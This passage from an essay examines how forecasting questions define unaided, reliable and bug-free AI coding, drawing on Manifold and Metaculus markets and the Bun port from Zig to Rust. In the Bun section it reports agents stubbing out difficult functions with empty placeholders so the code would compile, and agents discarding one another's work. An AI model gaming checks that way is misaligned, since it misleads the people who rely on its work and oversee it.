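If *p* is 30% and the tests accept one bad attempt in ten, this is 0.30/0.37, or about 81%. If they accept half of the bad attempts, it falls to 0.30/0.65, or about 46%. Guillaume's rule therefore makes the system responsible for checking its own work, which seems sensible for a question about doing a job without help.

Guillaume's rules leave some cases open. In a 2025 comment, a trader claimed that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could already do the task together, with GPT-5 reading the whole codebase and writing a plan for Claude Code to carry out. If a script passes the plan between the models, the script is scaffolding, which Guillaume would probably allow. If a person improves the plan before pasting it into Claude Code, that person is helping midway. The trader added that the rest depended on how one wrote the prompt, which could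 mean a short request or a long specification.

Guillaume was less precise about who would judge the result. He preferred a public benchmark but knew of none, and otherwise intended to follow the consensus of online forums. This may be why one trader found the criteria too loose to invest much in. Another had bought NO because the conditions seemed unrealistically demanding. Guillaume also required 95% reliability, which made the conditions harder to meet.

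The archived copies don't show when the question opened. The oldest comments mention Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, so those comments can't be much older than the start of 2024, but the question may have opened before or after that. On Manifold, the chance was 36% with 103 traders in September 2024 and 30% with 141 traders in August 2025. The last copy is from then, more than four months before the deadline, and doesn't show how the question resolved.

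### The port of Bun

A much larger coding project in 2026 shows how hard it would be to apply these words. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes tools for developers. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), described how AI agents translated its 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port took 11 days and about 50 workflows (automated loops of agents), with as many as 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working at once.

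Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Claude model. His account is still useful because he lists many of his own interventions, including ones that make the agents look less independent.

He set the goal and decided that the new code should closely follow the old. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Before starting on all 1,448 files, he tried the process on three. For each file, one Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made corrections.

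The first attempt at the full set went wrong within about two minutes because the agents were using commands that temporarily removed or discarded one another's unfinished work. Sumner had Claude change the instructions to forbid those commands. Later, he wanted the code to compile into a runnable program, and some agents achieved this by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

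The placeholders show how a bad attempt can pass the system's own test. They compiled, so an agent that checked only whether its code compiled would have accepted them. Sumner judged them inadequate. He also compared much of the new code with the original and confirmed that the final tests had run before he merged the new version. The port still introduced 19 known regressions (errors absent from the old version), which the team later fixed.

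People had also helped a great deal before the project began. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks. The suite was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without being translated. Building such a suite for a new program could take years, but none of the four sets of rules in the table specifies whether having one counts as help.

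Whether the port was unaided depends on the reading:

- If "unaided" means that people didn't write the new code themselves, the port largely qualifies. Sumner's approach was to correct the process that produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand.
- If it allows the supervision an employer might give a team of programmers, the port probably qualifies.
- Under Guillaume's rules it doesn't qualify, because Sumner changed the agents' instructions during the work for reasons other than permissions. (It also came after the deadline, and a port to another language isn't quite a refactoring.)
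- Under Carlini's rule it clearly doesn't qualify.

"Minimal human intervention" would be just as hard to apply. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, or about 6,000 hours at 2,000 hours each. If he worked twelve hours on each of the 11 days, he spent 132 hours, which is only about 2% of that. But the few minutes in which he noticed the placeholders may have mattered more to whether the agents finished than many hours of watching.

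The answer also depends on how much of the project counts as the task. The files averaged about 370 lines, and the agents translated and reviewed most of them without a person looking at each one. For a question about translating a few hundred lines, that might count as unaided. However, Sumner reports that none of the code worked at that stage. Getting it to work took several more days of repairs under his supervision.

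A resolver would have trouble establishing these facts from a short summary. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes one step as letting the agents run and waiting about two days. Someone who read only that step could think Sumner had left the agents unattended, but he says he monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days. The developer Willison (2026) wrote more cautiously that the software had automated much of the initial port. The project's public record contains thousands of code changes, including 306 between 2 and 3 a.m. one day, but it doesn't show whether Sumner was awake and giving instructions.

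Other developers have reduced one kind of help while relying on another. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* describes a refactoring that affected 189 files in a codebase of 717,000 lines. Nobody reviewed the code, but the agent had to follow a protocol that required a specification first. In Thoughtworks' *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026), a developer reports having read almost none of the roughly 150,000 lines that agents wrote for an application, but watched them work and noticed some problems. Both accounts come from the people who ran the projects. A question that ruled out only human code review might count either project, even though a person helped in other ways.

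### The case for a strict reading and for a loose one

The best reason to read "unaided" strictly is that a person can do the hardest part of a task while producing little of the result. Sumner had written the first version of Bun and had ported part of it from another language years earlier, so he knew what a good port looked like and which shortcuts to distrust. His success doesn't show that a company without such an engineer could get a similar port from an AI agent.

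A strict reading also makes forecasts easier to interpret. Carlini's rule allows an initial prompt but no human answers or corrections during the work, so a resolver doesn't have to decide whether an intervention was important. Under a looser rule, a question could resolve YES without any improvement in the models, because users had learned to write better instructions or become more patient about fixing mistakes.

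However, human workers rarely meet the strict standard. A programmer gets a description of the task, access to the company's computers, answers to her questions and comments from colleagues before anyone uses her code, and we still say she wrote it. If a forecaster wants to know when AI systems will do programmers' work, it is odd to deny those systems help that programmers get every day. The 2016 definition supports this objection by comparing machines with "human workers", although its word "unaided" supports the strict standard.

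A reasonable compromise would be to allow whatever help a competent person would normally get for the same job. Under this rule, Sumner's porting guide, the existing tests and his final approval wouldn't count against the agents, because a team of human engineers would have used all three. His other interventions are harder to excuse, since an experienced engineer shouldn't need to be told not to discard colleagues' work or leave functions empty to make a program compile.

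A beginner might need both warnings. By this standard, the agents did the port about as independently as a large team of closely supervised junior programmers, and much less independently than a contractor whom Sumner could have left alone until delivery. A question writer who adopted the compromise would therefore have to specify how experienced the human in the comparison is.

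## "Reliably", "bug-free" and "working": how often and how well a system must succeed

A system can operate without human help and still fail most of the time. Question writers tried to rule this out with "reliably", which concerns how often a system succeeds, and with "bug-free" or "working", which concern how good the result must be.

### Tasks, rate and trials

A system's reliability is its success rate over a stated set of tasks. A question that uses the word "reliably" should state the tasks, the required rate and the number of trials needed to establish it. Guillaume's refactoring question on Manifold set a 95% success rate across several common programming languages but didn't say how many successes would be enough.

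If a system's true success rate is *r* and its attempts are independent, it succeeds *n* times in a row with probability *r*ⁿ. To support a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, the run has to be so long that a system below that rate would complete it less than 5% of the time. That takes 59 successes:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049.

Fourteen successes in a row are enough to rule out success rates below 80% at the 95% confidence level, because a system with an 80% success rate would achieve this only about 4.4% of the time (0.80¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). One success rules out only rates below 5%, so it is odd that Metaculus uses the word "reliably" in its question on general AI but accepts one demonstration.

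| Rate to support | Successes needed in a row | Chance that a system with a true rate of 99% passes | Code to check at 10,000 lines per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 95% | 50,000 lines |
| 80% | 14 | 87% | 140,000 lines |
| 95% | 59 | 55% | 590,000 lines |
| 99% | 299 | 5% | 2,990,000 lines |

The third column shows that a system that succeeds 99% of the time, far above Guillaume's standard, would fail the 59-trial test almost half the time, because that test allows no failures. Allowing one failure in 93 trials supports the same claim and lets that system pass about 76% of the time, but then somebody has to judge 93 large programs, and even 59 of them would contain more code than all of Bun.

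A system that succeeds 80% of the time fails four times as often as one that succeeds 95% of the time. One trader on the refactoring question, who used GPT-4 every day, guessed that it was right about 80% of the time on average tasks. He thought a system that met Guillaume's 95% would eliminate most software engineering jobs overnight.

An average success rate can also hide complete failure on one kind of task. If one test project in twenty is written in C++, a system that never succeeds in C++ can still reach 95%. The rate also depends heavily on which tasks the tester includes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares software tasks whose results are easy to check with the tasks used by METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. At a 50% success rate, the AI systems of 2026 seemed able to handle easy-to-check tasks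 about 20 times longer than METR's. The author had expected a factor of about four. Someone who knew only that a system was "50% reliable at long coding tasks" could be wrong about the length of those tasks by a factor of about 20.

### Counting defects

"Bug-free" sets the permitted number of defects at zero. If programmers leave *d* defects per thousand lines, and the defects are independent, a program of *L* thousand lines has none with probability e^(−*dL*). At 0.1 defects per thousand lines, a 10,000-line program has one defect on average, and its chance of having none is

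e^(−0.1 × 10) = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37.

A 10,000-line program has a 95% chance of containing no defects if the defect rate is about 0.005 per thousand lines, or one in every 195,000 lines. The chance falls quickly as programs get longer. At 0.1 defects per thousand lines, a 50,000-line program has less than a 1% chance of having none, though the annulled question about programs of that size required only "working" ones.

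Real defects probably aren't independent, because one misunderstanding can cause errors in many functions. This makes flawless programs more common than the formula implies. If half of all programs had no defects and the other half had 0.2 per thousand lines, the average would still be 0.1, but about 57% of 10,000-line programs would have none.

Testing alone cannot show that a program has no bugs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer checking a billion of them per second would need around 10²² years to check them all. Random tests can only give an estimated upper limit on how often the program fails. For example, 3,000 random runs without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1%, but a program that people use a million times a day could still fail up to a thousand times daily.

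Formal verification, a mathematical proof that code matches a precise specification, covers every input, but whoever writes the specification can get it wrong. In a June 2022 discussion on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, one reader guessed that a specification precise enough to define "bug-free" would be about 10,000 lines long. Another thought the hard part of most software projects was finding out what the customer wants, which no proof about the code can establish.

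A single bug is enough to resolve a literal "bug-free" question NO, but testing can't prove that no bugs remain. To resolve the question YES, a resolver needs some convention, such as a period in which nobody finds a serious error. Khoja takes a similar approach in *AI and Its Consequences* to a much bigger task, an AI rewriting more than 500,000 lines of C in Rust, by waiting several months for the open-source community's verdict.

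Another Manifold question, about an AI that builds and maintains a web application, allows for bugs. The application needs at least 2,000 lines of code and 100 active users, and over a year the AI has to add at least four features and fix at least 20 bugs. This standard is closer to how people judge software they use, but it oddly excludes an application with only five bugs in its first year.

### The 10,000-line sentence on two platforms

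Both 10,000-line questions come from a bet that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk in 2022, after Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus listed five tasks that he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029. Musk would win if AI managed three of them. The fourth task was to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or by talking with a non-expert user. Gluing together code from existing libraries didn't count.

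Marcus had adapted the list from something he wrote with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University (Fortune, 2022), for a person working with Metaculus. Despite this early connection to forecasting, the sentence gives no success rate, number of trials or definition of a bug.

Metaculus' version keeps "reliably", "bug-free" and the 10,000 lines, and requires an AI to have the ability before 2030. Archived copies preserve the headline and the forecasts but no fine print. The headline omits the ordinary-language description, the non-expert user and the ban on combining existing libraries. Without that ban, a system could reach 10,000 lines partly by copying code others had already tested.

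In September 2024, the community prediction for the code question was 88%, according to the related questions listed beside Barnett's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, another question from Marcus's list. Marcus had arranged his tasks from easiest to hardest for most people, with cooking before code. The forecasters reversed that order, giving the cook only 27%. The latest archived forecast for the code question is 95%, with 237 forecasters, recorded in November 2025 on the page of LordNPython's annulled question.

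A forecast of 95% is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "bug-free". Even forecasters who were sure that AI would have the capability must have seen at least a 95% chance that a resolver would accept the evidence for it. Either the fine print gives a checkable definition of "bug-free", or the forecasters expected the resolver to be lenient.

On Manifold, the user vluzko opened a market on the same sentence but rewrote it, calling "bug-free" silly and untestable. According to the market's description, he will accept a program of at least 10,000 lines that has no more bugs than a human programmer's implementation. If one program has many small bugs and the other a few serious ones, he will decide which is better, and Marcus has no say in the result.

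Later clarifications made a YES resolution easier. Vluzko would accept a benchmark that let the AI ask questions about the description, run tests and submit its work more than once, much as a consultant would. The AI could also specialize in typical work, such as websites or data-structure libraries, and fail at highly secure code or an optimizing compiler. His reference point was the small and medium projects that a median programmer at a large technology company could complete.

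Comparing the AI with a person makes the question answerable in principle, but the number of trials is still unspecified. If human programs of this size had an average of 10 detectable bugs and the AI's had 15, the AI would match or beat the human in about 18% of single comparisons, assuming independent bugs. The number of bugs found also depends on how long the testers look. A fair comparison needs several descriptions, a human-written program for each, and equal testing of both programs, and vluzko doesn't say who would pay for that.

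He dropped "reliably" from his headline and didn't replace it with a rate in his description. He treated the word differently in his other markets on the list. His market on translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, requires success on at least 75% of the proofs published in arXiv's mathematics categories that year. Eleven successes in a row on randomly chosen proofs would support that rate with 95% confidence. His market on novels, Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, repeats "reliably" without defining it.

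Vluzko's market was at 80% in July 2025, below the Metaculus forecast, although his wording seems easier to satisfy. One possible reason is that a trader certain of YES would have earned only 25% by 2030, or about 5% a year. In the 2022 *Astral Codex Ten* discussion, a commenter who evidently worked on Manifold acknowledged that long-running markets can be inaccurate because tying up money for years isn't worthwhile.

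### What counts as gluing libraries together

A library is a collection of code that other programs can use, for example to draw a chart or process a payment. Read strictly, Marcus's ban on libraries could exclude nearly every modern program. Vluzko said he didn't know what Marcus meant and asked whether Marcus wanted 10,000 lines of assembly, the language closest to a processor's own instructions. Vluzko decided to ignore the ban and accept code that uses libraries no more than human programmers normally do.

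A narrower reading would make more sense: Marcus may have wanted to stop a 300-line script from getting credit for all the code in the large packages it connects. A resolver could do that by counting only newly written lines and still let the program call libraries. But Marcus may also have wanted the AI to solve the difficult parts itself, and counting new lines wouldn't ensure that, because new lines can be routine too. It's unclear from the sentence which he intended.

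Marcus still kept the wording, along with the ban, for one of the ten tasks in a new bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher (Marcus and Brundage 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*). To win, Brundage needs AI to do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* gave Marcus an 85.5% chance of winning, but this is a poor guide to the code task because the list also includes Nobel-caliber discoveries and Pulitzer-caliber books. *2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI had done fewer than four of the ten by the end of 2025 and had perhaps passed the one on reading comprehension.

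A 2026 result comes closer to the code task. Epoch AI, a research institute, had models reimplement existing programs without internet access or the original code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reimplemented gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Epoch checked the results with tests hidden from the models, so a model could not simply store the right answers.

This is good evidence that AI systems can write programs of roughly this size. The test doesn't require a definition of "bug-free", because it checks whether the new program behaves like the old one. If the original has a bug that the tests cover, the copy has to reproduce it. However, an existing program is a much more exact guide than a conversation with a non-expert. Gotree is also only one program, and by the arithmetic above, one success supports hardly any claim about reliability.

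### Rules from card games

Anthony's question on Metaculus, "Reliable automatic coding of described rules by 2030?", has closed to forecasts but has not yet been resolved. The median forecast among its 108 forecasters was 63%. It is number 495 on the site and probably dates from early 2017, since question 405 opened on the last day of 2016. The archived page has no fine print, but its tags include DeepMind, Hearthstone and Magic: The Gathering, which suggests a connection to Google DeepMind's *Collectible Card Game to Code Dataset*, made for training systems to generate the code that implements cards from those two games.

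Cards would suit a question about reliability better than programs in general, because every card has a short text, a new set supplies cards that the system hasn't seen, and a resolver can count how many work. But "reliable" could apply to each card or to the whole game. A system that codes each card correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 250 cards of a set right only about 8% of the time.

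A card that works alone may also fail in combination with another, and a set of 250 has 31,125 possible pairs. When a card's English text allows two readings, the system has to choose one before it can write the code. Whoever resolves the question would then need a ruling on the game's rules as well as a test of the program.

### Two thousand lines or five hundred

In December 2024 Logan Zoellner opened a Manifold market with much more detailed criteria, *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able* (2024). The model had to write a sophisticated program of 2,000 lines without human help, working from a design document of at most 3,000 words. The program needed several user interfaces, a database and processes running at the same time. It also had to combine several AI models, one of them less than 30 days old.

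The last condition partly serves the same purpose as Marcus's ban on libraries. The AI could not have seen a finished program that used such a new model, so it would have to write at least some of the code without an example. Zoellner otherwise allowed libraries, and the design document could recommend them.

Zoellner also defined "working" to mean that the program ran correctly and met every requirement in the document, and he later added that a person had to be able to use its interface. The AI could try as often as it liked if it identified the successful version itself. He didn't ask for a success rate, and traders soon noticed that someone could revise a prompt through many failures and submit only the version that worked. He banned this in April 2025 and said he would judge suspicious submissions himself. He could instead have run each submitted prompt 14 more times, which would have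 exposed most of those that had worked by luck.

Zoellner changed the number of lines within the first few days. In the Manifold comments, a trader objected that nobody could write a game like Zoellner's example, Genshin Impact, in 2,000 lines and asked what criteria he would use. Zoellner first answered that a 500-word prompt should produce at least 2,000 lines. After looking at one of his own recent attempts, he decided that 500 words were too few and announced new limits of 3,000 words and 500 lines. Manifold's automatic summary added the 500 lines to the description, but 2,000 remained in the title and the technical requirements.

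Zoellner himself may not have kept to the 500-line threshold. In a 2025 status update, he wrote that the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could consistently write about 250 lines, and that AI was about three doublings away from a YES. Three doublings would bring it to about 2,000 lines, but reaching 500 would take only one. The market fell from 57% with four traders before April 2025 to 12% with 26 traders in December. Some of them may have been betting on a 500-line program and others on a 2,000-line one.

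### Repairing a test or moving the threshold

Vluzko has a good defense against any charge of loosening the question so that a machine can pass. Readers on *Astral Codex Ten* pointed out that people can't consistently write 10,000 lines without a bug either, certainly not without testing, so the programmers AI is supposed to be compared with would fail the literal test. Marcus's own letter supports a human standard, because it describes general intelligence as having "reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

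One reader defended setting a standard higher than people can meet, arguing that people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers because they make slips, but a computer that can do each step should be able to do them all. This argument is fair for tasks with a definite answer. It is less convincing for a program based on a customer's description, because some "bugs" are disagreements about what the customer wanted, which more careful execution won't remove.

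Vluzko's version seems the better forecasting question, but it can't show whether Marcus was right. An AI could match human programmers in 2029 and still leave a few bugs in every large program. Vluzko would then resolve YES, even though Marcus's prediction had held. The market's title puts "reasonably" before "bug-free" but also labels the question "Gary Marcus benchmark #4", so readers might mistake the 80% for the chance that Marcus is wrong.

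Marcus worded his threshold for code the same way in 2022 and 2024. In June 2024, however, he added a requirement to the Musk bet that a single system complete three of the five tasks. He called this a clarification, and it fits the word "general", but it also made the bet harder for Musk to win two years after Marcus proposed it.

Zoellner's change is harder to defend than vluzko's. A correct 2,000-line program is difficult but not impossible to write. Zoellner had found that his prompt was too short, which is a reason to allow a longer prompt, not a shorter program. He had created this market by copying an earlier one and changing the deadline, and he could have made another copy for 500 lines. Traders would then have known which program they were betting on, and the difference between the two prices would have shown how much they thought the extra 1,500 lines mattered.

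## Job titles as standards: "entry-level coder" and "small feature"

After vluzko replaced Marcus's "bug-free" with a comparison to a human programmer, someone still had to compare the bugs in two programs. In another market, he used a human job as the standard, asking whether there would be entry-level AI coders by 2026. He resolved it NO in January 2026. Six months earlier, James Grugett had resolved a market on AI agents coding "small features" YES, even though he was judging older agents.

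### Why authors chose a job

A job title saves the question writer from listing requirements. A new programmer has to understand a vague request, find the right files, test her change and respond to criticism, all well enough to keep her job. Most readers can picture such a person more easily than 10,000 lines of code. People also care more about a job than a line count, because a system that can do the job may affect their wages.

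But a job title doesn't specify which worker the AI has to match. Entry-level coders range from the best graduate of a leading university to the weakest graduate who found a job. The firm matters too, because a bank with thirty-year-old software gives new programmers different work from a startup that builds websites.

The job title also doesn't settle what the AI has to do to pass. It might have to be able to do the work, be useful to the person who delegates it, or be used by companies instead of hiring people. Hiring decisions are weak evidence of ability, because one company can stop hiring graduates when its managers believe a sales pitch, and another can keep hiring them because its security rules forbid AI agents.

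Programmers don't use these titles consistently either. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) describes a scale by Dan Shapiro that names some stages of AI programming after jobs. At the "junior developer" stage, a person works alongside the model and still reviews every line. Vluzko wanted an AI that could take a task and return finished work, which is closer to the next stage on Shapiro's scale, "the developer".

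The meaning of a title can also broaden after people have started betting. Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* refers to a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, and its headline mentions only "coding ability". Its creator later explained that the AI would have to replace any human developer in all technical work, including designing systems, monitoring them and setting priorities, but not AI research. A trader thought this was the right decision but not what the criteria had implied.

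### Vluzko's entry-level coder

According to vluzko, his question had been open for almost four years when he resolved it, which would date it to early 2022, before ChatGPT. The criteria on Manifold describe a "just out of undergrad" coding loop. The AI receives a task in ordinary language, perhaps in an email, and makes a separate copy of the code to work on. It edits the code, writes tests and submits the result as a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues can review. It also has to discuss testing and requirements with managers. Several models could share the work.

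A system can do all of these steps badly. One trader asked how well the AI had to perform, because he thought someone could already assemble a poor version with LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software. Another suggested that it had to be good enough for many companies to give it tasks they had once hired graduates to do. He thought it could be somewhat worse than a graduate because it would be much cheaper.

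Vluzko answered that the AI had to work as well as an entry-level coder, and that the question would most straightforwardly resolve YES if technology companies started using AI for such work. A trader found this vague. He expected some companies to run the whole loop with mediocre results, which would help their programmers without replacing any particular one.

Vluzko described the standard in several ways over the years:

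| When | Vluzko's description | What a resolver would have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| At opening | The AI can go through the full loop | Whether it can complete each step |
| 2023 or 2024 | It works as well as an entry-level coder, most simply shown by companies using it | Its work beside a graduate's, or what companies do |
| March 2025 | Existing AIs "cannot already replace" such coders | Whether an employer could do without the graduate |
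| January 2026, on resolving | He finds it useful to hand over a junior's workload and only review the result | His own experience |
| January 2026, in reply | He is indifferent between the AI and a new coder | Which of the two he would choose |

The hiring version would have been hard to apply even with good data. Another trader pointed out that companies reorganize work when they get new tools. If a senior programmer with an AI agent can also do a junior's work, the company never advertises the junior job. A graduate then misses out on a job, even though no AI holds an entry-level position.

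### The summary that ruled out every model

In March 2025 Isaac King asked vluzko how good the AI had to be. He thought existing systems could already do the loop, just not very well, and mentioned Claude, which was then playing Pokémon in public. Vluzko replied that existing AIs couldn't replace entry-level coders.

Manifold's software added a summary of this to the criteria. The summary defined "existing AIs" as current models available "at the time of resolution" and stated that they could not count as fully replacing entry-level coders. To qualify, an AI had to complete the loop "beyond what current systems can achieve".

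Read literally, the summary makes YES impossible, because it excludes any AI available on the resolution date, and vluzko could only judge an AI that was available then. Vluzko had made a factual claim about the systems of March 2025, and the software turned it into a rule about whatever systems existed later.

Traders evidently didn't take the rule literally. Manifold traders gave YES a 60% chance on April 4, a month after the summary appeared, and 72% three days later. Vluzko didn't cite the summary when he resolved the question, and AdamK, who disputed the outcome, didn't mention it either. The summary may have done no harm, but a trader who took it literally would have bought NO and profited without knowing anything about AI.

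### A workload he didn't want to hand over

Vluzko wrote that the standard felt "incredibly close". He chose NO because he didn't find it useful to give Claude Code a junior developer's amount of work and then just review what it submitted. He added that this might change the following year.

AdamK thought vluzko had resolved the question wrongly and should have allowed a discussion first. He argued that "just out of undergrad" is not an especially strict standard. In his view, an AI could meet it without matching a junior developer at everything or beating the best new graduates, and it made no sense to call the best AI systems worse than the median new graduate. He accepted that working with an AI takes a different kind and frequency of interaction from working with a colleague. But he wrote that if vluzko had meant to ask whether delegating was useful to vluzko personally, the question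 should have specified that earlier.

AdamK is right that usefulness is a different test. Suppose a programmer needs *h* minutes to do a task herself, *e* minutes to explain it to an agent and *r* minutes to review the result. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and when it fails she does the task from scratch. Delegating saves her time on average if

*e* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*h* < *h*, which means *p* > (*e* + *r*)/*h*.

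If explaining a task to an agent takes 10 minutes and reviewing its work takes 20, a programmer who would need an hour to do the task saves time on average when the agent succeeds more than half the time. A programmer who would need four hours saves time if it succeeds more than one time in eight, and one who would need half an hour never does, even with a perfect agent. The same AI can therefore pass or fail depending on who delegates to it, and vluzko didn't specify who that would be in the question.

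A new graduate might fail this test too. In her first weeks she can take up more of an experienced colleague's time than she saves, and firms hire her partly for what she will learn. An AI that matched her exactly could still be useless by vluzko's measure.

His reading still has some merit, because the loop in the criteria includes working with managers, and a manager who would rather do the work himself has some evidence that the loop isn't working. One trader who bought 2,500 mana of NO called the exchanges with managers "a deceptively high bar". Usefulness can also be a good standard if the question's creator announces it. The creator of Manifold's *Could most developers stop coding in 24 months?* proposed in the comments that "could" should mean that developers would be more effective at their jobs if they stopped writing code, and asked whether that was fair. vluzko hadn't done this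 with his own definition.

### Whether the market agreed

Vluzko told AdamK that he'd had almost four years to request clarifications, and that he could also have asked for a YES resolution when coding agents became popular or asked why the price was so low. AdamK replied that he hadn't been watching the market closely and that the resolver was responsible for applying the criteria.

The complaint about clarifications is weaker than it sounds, because at least two other traders had asked how good the AI had to be. The answers they got were about performance equal to a graduate's, adoption by companies and replacement of workers, not about whether vluzko himself would find the agent useful.

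His other argument was that discussion is unnecessary when the resolver and the market strongly agree, because the market "already represents the consensus". The agreement was not overwhelming on December 14, 2025, when Manifold traders still gave YES a 25% chance. The price may have fallen further by January 6, when vluzko resolved the question, but only one more trader joined in between.

More importantly, the price reflected how traders expected vluzko to resolve the market. A trader who was sure that AI had met the criteria but expected vluzko to resolve NO had no reason to buy YES. If every trader had held both views, the price would have been close to zero even though all of them believed the correct resolution was YES.

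Vluzko had also influenced the price himself. In Manifold's copy of July 12, 2025, YES was at 67%. He could have resolved the question YES on any day after that, so each week in which he didn't suggested that the latest agents hadn't convinced him. If traders had expected a YES to be equally likely to arrive on any remaining day, his silence alone would have brought the chance down to about 11% by December 14:

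1 − 0.33^(18/173) ≈ 0.11.

The actual price was higher, perhaps because some traders expected vluzko to decide only at the deadline. But the price could have fallen from 67% to 25% without anyone becoming more pessimistic about AI, and the low price he cited partly reflected his own inaction.

The problem gets worse if traders know that a resolver may defer to the price. Suppose there is a 30% chance that he will follow whichever side of 50% the market is on. Otherwise he judges for himself, and traders think he would then choose YES 40% of the time. If the market is below 50%, the right price is 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28. If it is above 50%, the right price is 0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58. Both prices are self-consistent, so the outcome could depend on where the price started, even if nobody's opinion of AI changed.

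Vluzko gave his own reason for resolving NO and cited the market price only to explain why he hadn't paused for a debate. The price gives some support for not pausing, since it suggests that a NO wouldn't have surprised most traders, but it can't show that the AI had failed to meet the criteria.

### Isaac King's trial

King offered more direct evidence before the question closed, reporting that he had spent over $200 trying and failing to get Claude to complete a programming project. He thought anyone he would want to hire as a junior developer could do it easily. Anthropic had released one newer Claude model since his attempt, but he had heard it wasn't much better.

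AdamK asked him to consider American computer science graduates of 2019 who found full-time programming jobs within a year, and to say what fraction could have met King's full specification in under 80 hours, with about as much feedback as he had given Claude. AdamK considered 80% "a very, very generous upper bound". He clearly expected many to fail, though he didn't claim that hardly any would succeed.

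The more graduates who would succeed at King's project, the stronger the evidence that a system that fails it is worse than a graduate. Suppose a worse system would fail 90% of the time. If 80% of graduates would succeed, a failure is 4.5 times as likely from the worse system as from one at graduate level. If only half would succeed, it is 1.8 times as likely, and a single failure is weak evidence. Nobody gave King's project to a group of graduates, so both men were arguing from guesses about the success rate.

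King and AdamK also had different people in mind. King's standard was a junior he would want to hire, which the median graduate might not meet. Their budgets differed too. At $40 an hour, King's $200 would pay for five hours of a graduate's time, while AdamK's imaginary graduates had up to 80 hours, worth $3,200. King's figure leaves out his own time, which might have cost more than the $200, but his result doesn't show what Claude could have done with sixteen times the money.

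By choosing 2019, AdamK also avoids a standard that rises whenever AI improves. A graduate hired in 2025 could use Claude Code herself, and if she used it sensibly, she would rarely do worse than Claude Code alone. Vluzko probably had the graduates of 2022 in mind, but his criteria don't give a year.

### Grugett's small feature

Grugett's question was narrower. It probably opened around the start of July 2024, since its closing date was July 2, 2025 and its title includes the words "in a year". He limited his own part to a paragraph or so of instructions and a few comments on the result, and he wanted the whole process to take under 30 minutes and work "fairly reliably".

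On his blog, Grugett had divided software automation into five levels, modeled on those for self-driving cars. At the first level an AI completes lines of code, at the second it writes whole functions, and at the third a person guides it through whole features. He thought the third level could cut the time for a feature from three hours of concentrated work to 15 minutes, a twelvefold speedup. The question's 30-minute limit required only a sixfold speedup. He gave the third level a 50% chance of arriving within a year and 75% within two.

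He had tried an agent called MentatBot the day before he opened the market. Its pull request impressed him at first, but almost every change turned out to be slightly wrong. It had written a helper function but failed to use it where needed, and it had edited some files it should have left alone.

Grugett gave traders more precise answers than vluzko had. He said "fairly reliably" meant 90% of the time, and that he could give the agent general documentation about the code but not detailed instructions for making the particular change. In January 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of YES at 72%. One of them predicted a controversial resolution, and a comment below refined this to "a controversial yes resolution".

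Part of the worry was Grugett's new business. On July 4, 2024, he had built the first version of a coding agent that became the company Codebuff, and he later left Manifold to run it. He told traders that he hadn't imagined building one when he created the market. One complained that an agent designed by the question's author, perhaps tuned to Manifold's code, changed the odds considerably. Grugett replied that he would try to raise his expectations if his agent seemed especially good with that code, though he doubted it would be. The offer was fair, but it made the threshold depend on which agent he tested. By February the probability on Manifold had risen to 80%, and one trader thought that Devin, another company's agent, already met the criteria.

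### The largest YES holder's trials

A user named ian, who worked on Manifold, wanted to test agents on its code before the market closed. He also held the most YES shares. Another trader, CalibratedNeutral, asked that Grugett or some other neutral developer do the testing, because he had a lot at stake himself. Ian agreed this was reasonable and suggested two other people, or a test by Grugett on Codebuff's own code. CalibratedNeutral accepted either option as long as Grugett decided whether the result met the criteria.

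Trials on Manifold's code went ahead anyway, and traders posted the results:

- Ian reported that someone called stephen had produced a feature with two prompts in what he thought was under 10 minutes, and he bought 5,000 mana of YES. The code still contained a type error (a mismatch between kinds of data). CalibratedNeutral noted that more than 30 minutes had passed since the first comment and called the trial a failure. Ian answered that they had stopped paying attention.
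- The agent in the code editor Cursor made a good start on a filter for small bets in five minutes. After testing and a second prompt, the filter was ready in less than 20.
- Ian had Cursor's agent add a way for moderators to delete spam comments. The prompt took a minute, the agent needed five, and testing took another five to ten.

The first trial shows that even a limit in minutes can be ambiguous. The agent and its users may have worked for only 10 minutes, but the feature wasn't finished half an hour after they started. "The whole process" suggests that the limit includes time when people are doing something else, although the agent is hardly to blame if a person forgets to check the result.

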